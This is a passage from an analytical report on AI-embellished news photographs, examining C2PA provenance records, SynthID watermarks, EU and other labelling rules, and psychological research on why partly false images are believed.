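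The coordinates can also be percentages, which the white paper recommends for pictures that may later be resized. If a website halved the width of this one to 2,000 pixels, a rectangle starting at pixel 2,400 would lie outside the frame, while one starting 60% of the way across would still be in the right place. For video, a record can combine an area with a stretch of time, as in the white paper's example of an AI face replacement on one speaker between 32.5 and 47 seconds. Such a record would be valuable for short false passages in long recordings, which detectors can easily miss.

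### Where the example breaks down

Most files have no provenance record yet, so the camera in the example probably would not have signed the picture. The editing program could still write an "opened" action, but the picture that action pointed to would have no manifest. Checking software marks such a picture as having unknown provenance, which doesn't count as an error. The program can then record that it added a fire to a picture of a protest, but not that a camera took the picture. If the whole crowd were AI-generated too, the record of the edit might look exactly the same.

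The program may also leave the edited region out of the record. According to the white paper, editing tools that do not work within clearly defined areas may omit the "changes" entry without making the record invalid. Instruction-based editors are one example. The record still contains the composite source type, but that type covers correction and enhancement as well as invented objects, so an invented fire in the street and a slightly cleaner sky would have the same code.

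The white paper's examples make this even less clear. It defines another source type, trainedAlgorithmicMedia, as material that a model created entirely, without existing media as its main input. But it also uses that type for an "enhanced" action on a picture opened from an existing file. Software that read the whole sequence of actions would find the earlier picture, but a platform that checked only the source type could label a sharpened photograph as entirely fabricated.

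Someone could exploit this ambiguity to discredit a real photograph. In a scenario from Young and colleagues, an attacker takes an authentic picture, makes a trivial change with an AI tool and circulates the result. The new record correctly shows that AI was used, but a crude label makes the whole picture look synthetic. The attack fails in this scenario if the checking site shows the thumbnail and the edited area, because viewers can see how little changed. Young and colleagues also expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic content, which would make a bare notice of AI use less informative every year.

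A screenshot drops the record because it is a new file. C2PA partly remedies this by storing a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Checking software can search for it using either a fingerprint, which is a short code that stays similar when a picture is resized, or an identifier hidden in a watermark. In the example, this might recover the manifest with the fire's coordinates, but its hash would not match the screenshot, so someone might have made further changes. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 required a matching hash. They advise against showing the public weaker matches unless they are clearly marked as weaker, though investigators could still use them as leads.

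The signer may also lie. A signature makes later changes to a statement detectable, but it doesn't show that the statement is true. In a scenario from C2PA's guidance, a citizen journalist films civil unrest and signs the video. Years later, someone else replaces the video's provenance record and presents the video as evidence of recent unrest. A news producer can catch this by finding the original provenance record in a repository, but only if the journalist stored a copy there.

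Finally, the phone may have added invented detail before it signed the photo. Young and colleagues mention that photo apps can apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. If an app sharpened a distant face in the protest at the moment of capture, the camera's signature and hash would cover the invented features too, and the record would correctly show no later edits.

### What a valid record establishes

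A valid record establishes that a particular signer made statements about a file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since, apart from any parts the hash skips. Whether to believe the statements depends on how much one trusts the signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that legitimate signers can sign misleading statements, and the resulting record can still pass every cryptographic check. For example, a camera can sign an accurate record of photographing a toy on rubble even if someone placed the toy there for the picture.

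C2PA deliberately leaves open whether an edit is important. Its principles state that the specification should not include judgments about whether a set of provenance data is good or bad. The specification does define an "editorial transformation" as one that alters the meaning or intent of the content, which is close to the idea of a material change. But someone still has to decide whether a given edit fits that definition.

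The second premise is therefore right about what the standard guarantees, but a complete record could show more than the premise implies. If the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong had come with a full history, a viewer could have compared her dry face in the thumbnail with the tears in the final version. A thumbnail would have helped less with the sharpened still of Pretti, because even the full-sized frame did not clearly show what he was holding.

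### SynthID and the photograph from Kuwait

SynthID makes small changes to pixel values that people don't notice but a trained detector can recognise. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues reported in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. The mark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot that would remove a C2PA record. But a watermark can hold much less information than a C2PA record, often little more than an identifier.

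Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says a positive result means Google's models created or edited "all or part" of the file. A positive result can therefore be correct even when the event is real, as with the encounter in the photograph of the US pilot in Kuwait.

Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a portal that highlights the areas of an image most likely to contain the watermark. This might help locate a new fire if the editing program had watermarked only the fire, but if the program had redrawn and marked the whole frame, the highlighting would cover the protesters too.

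The table compares three pictures made with a tool that adds both a watermark and a C2PA record, assuming the tool follows the white paper's definitions of the source types.

| Picture | Watermark test | Source type in the record | What a complete record could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened photograph | Positive, probably across the frame | Composite with AI | Thumbnail of the blurry original |
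| Photograph with a fire added | Usually positive | Composite with AI | Thumbnail without the fire, and its coordinates |
| Wholly generated picture | Positive | Created by AI | No earlier photograph |

A watermark test alone cannot reliably distinguish the first row from the third. Other detectors have the same limit because a redrawn photograph and a generated one can both contain a model's traces throughout. The most useful evidence is an earlier version of the file, found in a record or, as with the Kuwait picture, by searching Telegram. In the AFP article published by Dawn, Evangelos Kanoulas, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, warned that enhancement can make a protest look more violent or a crowd look larger. In either case, the test would be positive even though the event was real.

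A negative result also needs caution. Google's help page says the absence of a watermark means that Google's AI did not make or edit the picture, but it also lists "Likely too small an edit" among the reasons for an unclear result. A few added tears might be too small. Young and colleagues also cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost completely with little visible damage. In August 2026, the news site Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

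### Cameras and tools in late 2026

Young and colleagues list several cameras and phones with built-in C2PA records, including Google's Pixel 10, Nikon's Z6 III, Leica's M11-P and Canon's EOS R1. Sony has offered signatures to news organisations, and Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that it has now opened its verification service to individual photographers, who need a licence. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check that can distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a picture on a screen. As of December 2026 the system covers only still images, so it could not have signed the videos that documented the Pretti shooting.

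Apple's Reference Image feature, introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, is separate from C2PA and requires the user to switch on a special camera mode before taking the picture. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the camera sensor signs the raw data before the phone can process it. The phone's security chip then signs details such as zoom and exposure. The user can later send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, make the image viewable with as little processing as possible and sign the result.

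The user gets an ordinary photograph and a separate Reference Image. If someone adds a fire to the first, the second still shows the street without it. This addresses two of the failures above. The phone cannot add invented detail unnoticed before the sensor signs the image, and an editing tool's failure to record the altered region does less harm when the viewer has a full-sized original to compare. A checker could also subtract one picture from the other, but would have to allow for differences in processing. The photographer must also have chosen the mode in advance and be willing to share the Reference Image.

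Apple's feature cannot prove that the scene was real. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the possibility of photographing a screen. Apple also checks the raw data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that its technical paper does not specify whether this check looks for pictures of screens.

OpenAI has announced that it conforms to the C2PA standard, adds SynthID watermarks to its images and offers a public tool for checking whether a picture came from its software. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that also covers output from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. One test can therefore identify pictures from more AI tools, but not from those that add no watermark.

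### What platforms keep and show

Provenance records are of little use if social networks discard them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to several platforms, and none kept the record or let users open it, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any notice, labeling the clip "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. That label covers both a real scene with one false detail and a scene that never happened.

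Larger audits found similar gaps. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. For a second audit in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but the results were still inconsistent.

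Some of the failures came from platforms looking for different signals. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains the list of source types that C2PA uses, examined the March results. It found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had stored the source type in ordinary photo metadata instead of a C2PA record, and the other platforms apparently did not read that metadata.

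These audits used AI-generated material, so they don't directly measure how platforms treat a genuine photograph with one altered area. A fairer test for embellishment would upload the protest picture with its full record, then check whether the platform showed where the fire was added, a general AI notice or nothing. A platform could pass the existing audits with a general notice and still leave out what a viewer most needs to know, which is what part of the picture was altered.

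### Forged and contradictory records

In September 2025, users learned that Nikon's Z6 III could sign pictures it had not taken. Nikon had released firmware with C2PA support for the camera on 27 August. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack, a photographer, obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended its C2PA service, but that only stopped new users from installing certificates. It then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

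Revoking a certificate works only if checking software looks for the revocation, and the specification makes that check optional. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested a forged Nikon picture months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

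The same analysis found problems that could change the apparent history of a genuine photograph:

- The researchers replaced the time of signing without invalidating the record. This weakens the remedy for old footage of unrest that someone presents as new, since the news producer compares the dates on two records.
- They changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had put the location in a part of the file that the hash skips, and a checking tool displayed the false place without a warning.
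- A signed picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Someone could mistake the expired record for a sign of tampering.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. They object mainly to how the standard combines and checks its parts, since the underlying cryptography is well tested. The January 2026 version of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but the April version did not address the rest. They also criticise C2PA's certification programme for relying largely on what companies report about their own products.

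Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, later obtained a valid record that identified an AI-generated picture as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, a product with C2PA's highest security rating. Young and colleagues had warned that devices under a user's control are harder to secure than a company's own servers, and had recommended protected hardware for signing.

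A forged camera record could be especially harmful on an embellished picture. People might easily reject a picture of a pug in a cockpit, even with a camera signature, because the scene is absurd. A picture of a real protest with one fire added would match other footage of the place, date and crowd, and a camera signature would seem to confirm the fire as well.

### Honest witnesses and unsigned footage

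Supporters argue that signed originals are most valuable to people whose genuine evidence others call fake. Gregory, who leads the human rights organisation WITNESS, recalls that about fifteen years ago its staff began building tools to make trustworthy recordings, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria. If an altered copy circulates, a witness who has the signed original can show both what the camera recorded and what someone added.

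Young and colleagues go further and say they trust only a digital signature on the original to protect against claims that a real file is fake. Detectors can't offer the same assurance because they always make some mistakes. Both sources have a stake in the idea, since Microsoft co-founded C2PA and Gregory helped write its guiding principles. The technical argument is still sound if the signing device is secure, but a hostile audience may reject a valid signature as readily as a photograph.

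Critics worry about what a provenance record could reveal. C2PA's specification includes an example of a camera manifest with a GPS location, and the location of a protest photograph could help the police find the photographer. Users can leave out or remove some information, and C2PA encourages developers to give them that control, but a newsroom can check less when a witness removes more. Checking whether a signer's certificate has been revoked can also compromise privacy, because the permitted method queries an online service, which may learn which signer's work someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids it.

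Apple's design does not tie trust in a picture to the photographer's identity. Every finished Reference Image has the same Apple signature, and the system does not need a location. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that this anonymity still depends on Apple's cloud. An internet shutdown could also make the capture time less precise, because the camera can sign offline but the phone has to reconnect to obtain the later limit on that time. If the phone's last trusted time was noon on Monday and it reconnected at noon on Thursday, the proof might only show that the picture was taken sometime in those three days.

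Access to signing is also uneven, because it requires a recent phone or camera, sometimes a paid licence, and often some preparation. People who happen to witness a shooting may have none of these. A signing camera also would not have made it safer for the woman in Tehran to photograph the crews washing away protesters' blood.

The wider risk is that viewers will treat a missing signature as evidence of fakery. Young and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen as records become more common, and mention citizens' footage of human rights abuses as a case where other evidence may be needed. In the earlier example of 1,000 protest clips, 50 of them altered, suppose that cameras had signed a tenth of the genuine ones. Rejecting every unsigned clip would exclude all 50 altered ones, provided nobody had forged a signature, but it would also exclude 855 genuine clips and leave only 95.

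## Labels and disclosure rules for partly altered media

A full provenance record can show where someone altered a picture, but most viewers will see only an icon or a few words beside it. If the picture is a real photograph of a protest with a fire added, the label "AI-generated" is wrong, because a camera recorded the crowd and the street. "AI-modified" is correct, but it would also apply if the editor had only tidied the sky. "Fire added with AI" identifies the part viewers should disregard, but somebody has to know what changed and be willing to disclose it.

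In April 2024, Meta announced a "Made with AI" label for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*. Its software looked for standard signals that image generators and editing programs store in a file. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs that they had only retouched. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a picture of a basketball game and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it.

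In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. The new wording no longer made a false claim about real photographs, but it told viewers less. In September Meta moved the label for AI-edited pictures into the post's menu and kept it in plain view on wholly generated ones. An embellished picture of a real event would therefore get the less visible label.

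### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, to mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or manipulated. A deployer, a person or organisation using the system professionally, must tell viewers when the result is a "deep fake". The deployer's disclosure has to be visible because viewers can't see the provider's mark, which can be a watermark or signed metadata.

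The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these duties, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission does not expect providers to keep a full history of each file. A mark can comply by showing only that AI generated or manipulated the content, so the thumbnails and coordinates that would make a C2PA record useful for an embellished photograph remain optional.

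The Commission divides the legal definition of a deep fake into four tests, all of which a file must meet:

1. The content closely resembles its subject.
2. The subject exists, or plausibly could.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", which here means an animal or other living thing.
4. The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person who sees it.

An altered news photograph will usually meet the first three conditions, so most disputes will be about the fourth. That condition does not require intent to deceive, so someone who "enhances" a picture to help the police could still produce a deep fake. The deployer also has to consider the people likely to see the picture, including children and older people, rather than an average viewer. Impossible scenes that could not mislead anyone, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, fall outside the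 definition. The law therefore mainly covers plausible changes, which Zhuang and colleagues also found harder for software to locate.

Providers do not have to mark output from tools that assist with standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter the original or its meaning. The Commission's examples include minor colour correction, lightening, sharpening for clarity and removing dust spots, which is what Adnan Hajj said he was doing when he edited the Beirut photograph. Providers must mark the result if their tool substantially changes someone's face, or if it inserts, removes or replaces an object or person in a way that changes the meaning.

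The deployer's duty has no exception for standard editing, but under the fourth test, a small edit does not create a deep fake if it hardly affects whether viewers would think the picture is authentic. The Commission suggests that removing a passer-by could be such an edit, depending on the context. It is stricter about journalism, where substantial changes to the background may mislead if they go beyond normal editorial practice. News agencies can be stricter still, as the Associated Press was with Narciso Contreras.

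Applying these tests comes close to judging whether a change is material. C2PA's standard leaves that question open, but under Article 50 someone has to answer it before deciding whether to add a label. The second premise is therefore less true of the law than of the technical standard. But the viewer still sees only the label, not the reasoning behind it.

### Which duties apply now

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed only part of the first. Providers whose systems were already on the market got four extra months to add machine-readable marks, and that period ended on 2 December. The regulation also delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2027 and 2028, but those rules are separate from Article 50.

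Nobody has to go back and label a deep fake made before 2 August 2026, so the duty to disclose doesn't cover the sharpened still of Alex Pretti or the picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears, both from January.

### The Code of Practice and its icons

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet these duties. Six independent experts led the drafting, and signing is voluntary. Providers that sign must generally combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark, and must offer a way to check for these marks. They don't have to offer forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in files that have lost their marks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Code describes such tools as too immature to meet the law's standards. That judgment is fair for the localizers and detectors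 tested above.

Deployers that sign must use an EU icon or an equivalent label. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes three versions:

| Icon | When to use it | Commission's example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | AI was involved, or the deployer adds its own text or an interactive explanation | A deep fake video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon |
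| Fully AI-Generated | AI made everything, apart from the human prompt | A generated video of a politician or a fictional event |
| Partially AI-Modified | AI changed part of something a person made, turning it into a deep fake | A politician's face swapped into an authentic photograph |

The third icon fits embellishment well and would have avoided the error in Meta's first label, but deployers don't have to use it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird that found only the letters "AI" are compulsory. The Code encourages signatories to add "generated" or "modified". Bird & Bird suggests that copyright may be one reason, because a compulsory "generated" label could imply that a work had no human author and so no protection. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) records that an early draft had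 a formal scheme for separating AI-generated from AI-assisted content, which the experts dropped in the second draft.

In the Commission's user tests, the basic icon did better on every measure when a word such as "modified" accompanied it, although the Commission's summary gives no figures. The custom text could be more useful still. Following the "voices" example, a newspaper could print "fire in street added with" before the icon. The Code does not require this much detail, and providing it would be awkward for a sharpened picture with dozens of small invented details.

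PPC Land reports that the label must be visible when a person first sees the content and stay visible when someone downloads or reshares it. Signatories normally have to embed the label in the picture itself.

Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board, which represents the member states, have since assessed the Code as adequate. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show that their own measures are good enough. The Digital Omnibus states that such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity, so a practitioner's advice, repeated by PPC Land, that signatories gain a "presumption of compliance" seems to be wrong.

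### Three files under the rules

The table applies the Commission's guidelines to three photographs of the same protest. A "professional user" could be a newspaper, a campaign group or a government ministry.

| File | Must the provider mark it? | Must a professional user label it? | Must a private user label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly brightened photograph | No | No | No |
| Photograph with a fire added | Yes | Yes | No |
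| Blurry still sharpened with AI | Depends on what the tool invented | Depends on whether the result misleads | No |

The brightened photograph is the simplest case because the Commission lists lightening as a standard edit. The exception for such edits does not cover extreme changes in brightness or contrast that alter a photograph's meaning, and the Reuters handbook sets the same limit.

The fire is nearly as clear a case, because it changes what the picture shows about a real event and viewers would take it for part of the scene. But the last column contains a large exemption. The AI Act places no duty on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, and the Commission's examples include individuals who post deep fakes on social media. The provider still has to mark the picture. A person who regularly earns money from such posts, such as a paid influencer, counts as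 a professional and would not be exempt.

The sharpened still is the hardest to classify. The Commission lists sharpening, and even "pixel filling" for clarity, as standard edits, but it also says that standard editing does not generate new content. A generative upscaler does generate new content. In the Pretti still, the software removed an agent's head and added a wedding band, which is hard to describe as a technical correction. The sharpened photograph of the US pilot in Kuwait is a less clear case, because the invented details of his face hardly change what the photograph shows.

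A provider has to design its marking system without knowing which pictures people will upload. The same tool might sharpen a holiday snap and then a frame from a shooting, with no way to detect that the second matters more. The exceptions allow a provider to omit the mark but don't require it to, so the safest policy is to mark every output. The mark then becomes a poor guide to whether anything important changed. A newsroom that uses the tool knows much more about the context. If it sharpened a frame to show what a man was holding, it could hardly argue that changes to his hand were insignificant.

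A lighter rule applies to satire. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This applies only if the satire is evident to the audience. The White House called its picture of Armstrong a meme after people asked about it. A European ministry that posted a similar picture today, with a caption describing a real arrest, would probably not qualify for the lighter rule. The Commission considers that the ordinary labelling rule applies when content is both informative and creative.

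### When nobody adds the label

A provider or deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities, but the authorities then have to establish who used the AI.

The altered still from Hamadan shows how difficult that can be. If staff at Israel's Foreign Ministry had made such a picture after the rules took effect, the ministry could have been a deployer, because the law also covers organisations outside the EU that direct or authorise distribution within it. If they had only posted a picture that was already altered, they would have had no duty under Article 50. Misbar could not establish whether the staff altered the picture or found it that way. A European broadcaster that took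 an altered portrait from the internet, as MS NOW did, would also have no duty under Article 50, although media law or professional rules might still require a label.

Labels can also disappear when people reshare an image, as happened with the AI label on the image of the robbed couple in Paris. The rules were already in force, but people who reshared the image had no duty to restore the label because they had not used the AI. A label embedded in the picture would have been harder to lose, though anyone could still crop out a label placed in a corner.

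Social networks that only carry what users post are not deployers either. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not require it. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, does require the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent labels on deceptive images as one possible measure. These labels can cover images made without AI, so a platform could also label a modern equivalent of Hajj's photo with cloned smoke.

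Slaughter and May find no clear answer in the Code on who would be responsible if someone stripped the marks from a deep fake and spread it. It could be the platform that carried the fake or the provider whose marks failed. Someone who sets out to deceive has little reason to add a label and good reason to remove the marks, so visible labels are most likely to appear on files from people willing to disclose what they did.

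### China, India and California

China places duties on more of the people involved. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require users who publish AI-generated content to declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and add notices that distinguish confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. The duty to add a visible label builds on earlier rules for services that generate or significantly change content. A private person who posted the protest picture with a fire would therefore have a duty in China but not under Article 50.

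India's amended information technology rules, which took effect in February 2026, explicitly cover computer-altered material that appears real. They exclude routine, good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, as long as it doesn't materially alter the substance, context or meaning. This report defines a material change in a similar way. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

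California relies more on the companies that make the tools. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in content their systems create and to offer users a visible one for content the systems create or alter. Users decide whether to include the visible disclosure, so the protest picture could lawfully circulate without it. A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to August 2026 and, from 2027, will require large platforms to show users the available provenance data.

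### What labels do to belief

A label on an embellished picture should reduce belief in the added element but not in the core event. Most experiments have tested simpler outcomes, such as whether people understand a label or believe a labeled headline.

A label's wording affects what people think it is for. In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* (2023), Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,100 people in five countries which content various terms should apply to. People associated "AI generated" with content made by AI, whether or not it was misleading, and associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content. A platform therefore can't rely on a plain AI label to warn people about a false detail.

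A plain AI label can also make people doubt true content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). The label lowered perceived accuracy and willingness to share for true and false headlines alike. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect.

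Altay and Gilardi attributed the effect to people assuming that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely by itself. If people make the same assumption about pictures, a bare "AI" label on the altered protest photograph could make them doubt the protest as well as the fire. That would support the fourth premise, but this is an inference, because a headline has no equivalent of the real crowd around the fire.

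Labels may also affect the items that don't have them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues proposed that people who see warnings on some false stories take the absence of a warning as a sign that a story is accurate. In one of their experiments, with more than 1,500 Americans, people who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. People who saw a "false" stamp on some headlines were willing to share 16% of the false headlines with the stamp and 36% of those without it.

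A third group saw "true" stamps as well as "false" ones, and its willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell to 27%. The effect apparently disappears when people have reason to think that nobody has checked an unstamped headline. Provenance records on genuine photographs might do something similar for pictures, but only if enough photographs had them.

Those stamps were verdicts on whether a story was true, while AI labels describe how someone made a file, so the result may not carry over. If it does, an embellished picture from someone who ignored the rules could gain credibility from the labels on other people's work. The consequences could be serious, because Indicator's audits found that platforms leave much AI-made content unlabelled.

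None of these experiments compared a "partly modified" label with a plain "AI" label on the same altered photograph. Researchers could test this directly by showing the protest picture to four groups, one with no label and the others with "AI", "AI-modified" or "Fire added with AI". They would then ask separately whether the protest took place and whether anything was burning. The best label would lower belief in the fire the most while leaving belief in the protest unchanged.

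## Why partly true claims are believed and remembered

The third premise is that people are more likely to believe a false element when it is added to something true than when it appears alone. Someone who sees the photograph of a protest with an AI-generated fire in the street might believe the fire was real, rate the whole picture as accurate because most of it is, or come to think worse of the protesters. Researchers have measured belief in the false part, belief in the message as a whole, and change of opinion. Only the first tests the premise directly, and few experiments isolate it.

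Someone who already despised the protesters could believe the fire was real without changing any opinion, while a person who doubted the fire could still call the picture mostly accurate because the crowd and the street look right. An experiment that collects only an overall accuracy rating may not distinguish this sceptic from someone who was completely fooled.

### A true claim before a false one

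*The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people believe a false claim more readily when a true one comes before it. The researchers wrote short social media posts, each with two claims joined by "therefore". One post began with the true claim that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and ended with the false claim that sustainability is about choosing the environment over people. Another post reversed the order of these claims, and others joined two true claims or two false ones.

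The researchers chose the claims by having 383 students rate 61 candidates. They kept true claims that the students recognised as true and false ones that they recognised as false, as long as liberals and conservatives rated them similarly. In the main experiment, 287 people recruited online each read one post and rated how truthful and how honest it was from 1 to 7. The table shows the average of the two ratings.

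| First claim | Second claim | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 5.3 |
| True | False | 5.0 |
| False | True | 4.1 |
| False | False | 4.0 |

Putting the true claim first raised the rating of a mixed post by 0.9 points. A false conclusion after a true opening lowered the rating by only 0.3 points, a difference that chance could explain, and a true conclusion after a false opening raised it by 0.1. The type of post accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.1). Readers seem to have judged each post largely by how it began. Barchetti and colleagues suggest that a true opening makes the writer look trustworthy and puts the reader in a mood to agree, though they did not test this explanation.

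The participants rated the post as a whole, not the false claim separately, so a reader who accepted that sustainability costs businesses money but doubted the rest could have given a middling score. That alone wouldn't explain why the same two claims scored lower in the other order, but the word "therefore" might, because it makes the first claim a reason for the second. High costs are at least a weak reason to think that sustainability puts people second, while the reversed post uses a slogan to support a fact about business. Part of the effect may come from the quality of the argument.

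In a second experiment, 425 people rated posts about genetically modified crops. The researchers also measured how profound the participants found grand-sounding nonsense, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Only those least impressed by the nonsense showed the half-truth effect on first reading. They gave posts that began with a true claim and ended with a false one an average rating of 3.1, and the reversed posts 2.2. For everyone else, the order made no reliable difference.

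Barchetti and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected discerning readers to check the opening claim and then stick to their verdict. If that explanation is right, a half-truth can mislead people who do some checking but stop too soon. A viewer of the altered protest picture would make a similar mistake if they searched for news of the protest, found that it had happened and then trusted the whole picture.

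### Partly and completely false stories

A German experiment varied how far a news story departed from the facts, rather than the order of claims, as the half-truth experiments had. Hameleers and three colleagues tested whether subtle or blatant lies about the pandemic were more believable, as he describes in *Covid-19 disinformation*. In July 2020, 1,490 adults each read a story about refugees arriving in the city of Mannheim and another about whether runners spread the virus. The researchers randomly assigned each participant accurate, partly false or completely false versions.

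In the accurate refugee story, people arrived by bus under strict rules and kept their distance from one another. In the partly false version, they arrived the same way but stood too close together. In the completely false version, they held illegal parties in the city, with loud music and barbecues. Participants then rated how credible the story was and how much they agreed with it.

On both topics, people found the partly false story less credible than the accurate one but more credible than the completely false one. In the statistical model, the partly false refugee story scored 0.53 points below the accurate version on a seven-point scale, and the completely false one scored 1.55 points below. For the story about the runners, the differences were 1.05 and 1.78 points. The differences were smaller for people whose existing attitudes matched the story, so these figures may overstate the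 effect on an average reader.

Agreement with the stories about runners followed the same order. For the stories about refugees, people agreed with the partly false version about as much as with the accurate one, although the two made opposite claims about whether the refugees had kept their distance. Readers apparently showed little resistance to the false detail on a topic where many already had firm views.

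This evidence supports the third premise better than the half-truth experiments do, because it directly compares partial falsehood with complete falsehood. But the versions also differed in other ways. Standing too close together in a queue is ordinary, while refugees throwing illegal parties in a pandemic is lurid, and readers may have preferred the more plausible story. The researchers acknowledge that tone and political slant could have influenced the results. Zhuang and colleagues avoided a similar problem when testing software by putting plausible and absurd objects into the same photograph. A comparable test for readers would add a mundane falsehood and a lurid one to the same true story, then put both into an invented story.

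An image can be plausible without being based on a genuine recording. The generated image of people cleaning blood off an Iranian street, for instance, matched a witness's account. If plausibility explains the German result, a well-chosen fabrication could be as believable as an embellished photograph. Embellishment would still be easier, because a real scene already contains most of the plausible detail.

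Hameleers concludes that subtle falsehoods may be more dangerous than blatant ones. They may well deceive more people, but each person they deceive is less wrong. Believing that refugees stood too close, for example, is a smaller error than believing that they held illegal parties. Credibility ratings cannot show which kind of falsehood does more harm overall, because that depends on how many people believe each version and what they do about it.

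### When selective truth persuades just as well

Most of this research is based on the assumption that a falsehood achieves something the truth could not. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in a randomised experiment, reported in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*. They used language models to write articles with a positive or negative slant. Some contained only true statements, selected from mainstream news reports to support the slant, while others included exaggerations or fabrications.

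The lies strongly affected people's feelings and opinions, but no more than selected facts did. Photographers select facts in roughly the same way when they point the camera at the worst-damaged street, as do editors when they crop out the intact buildings. The result suggests that such choices can shift opinion as much as a forgery can, and they leave no altered pixels for software to find.

Embellishing a picture of a real wrong may therefore be pointless as persuasion. Whoever altered the Hamadan still could have used a genuine frame of protesters standing motionless in front of a water cannon and added the documented number of people killed that week. Judging by Allen and colleagues' result, the invented jet of water would have turned few additional viewers against the Iranian government. The former Reuters photographer puzzled by the extra smoke over Beirut made much the same point.

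The result from Allen and colleagues is a serious objection to any claim that embellishment is especially persuasive, but it does not contradict the German experiment by Hameleers and colleagues. Allen and colleagues compared falsehood with selective truth, while Hameleers and colleagues compared partial with complete falsehood. Both results could hold for pictures: viewers might believe an embellished photograph more readily than a fabricated one, yet the genuine photograph might change their opinions as much as the embellished one.

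The objection is strongest when the added element only intensifies a true accusation, as the smoke and the water jet did, and much weaker when it adds a new factual claim. No selection of genuine pictures would have given X users a face for the masked agent who killed Renee Good. The sharpened still of Alex Pretti mattered to people who wanted to know whether he was armed, a question that general feelings about the shooting do not answer. An experiment that measures feelings and opinions will miss these effects.

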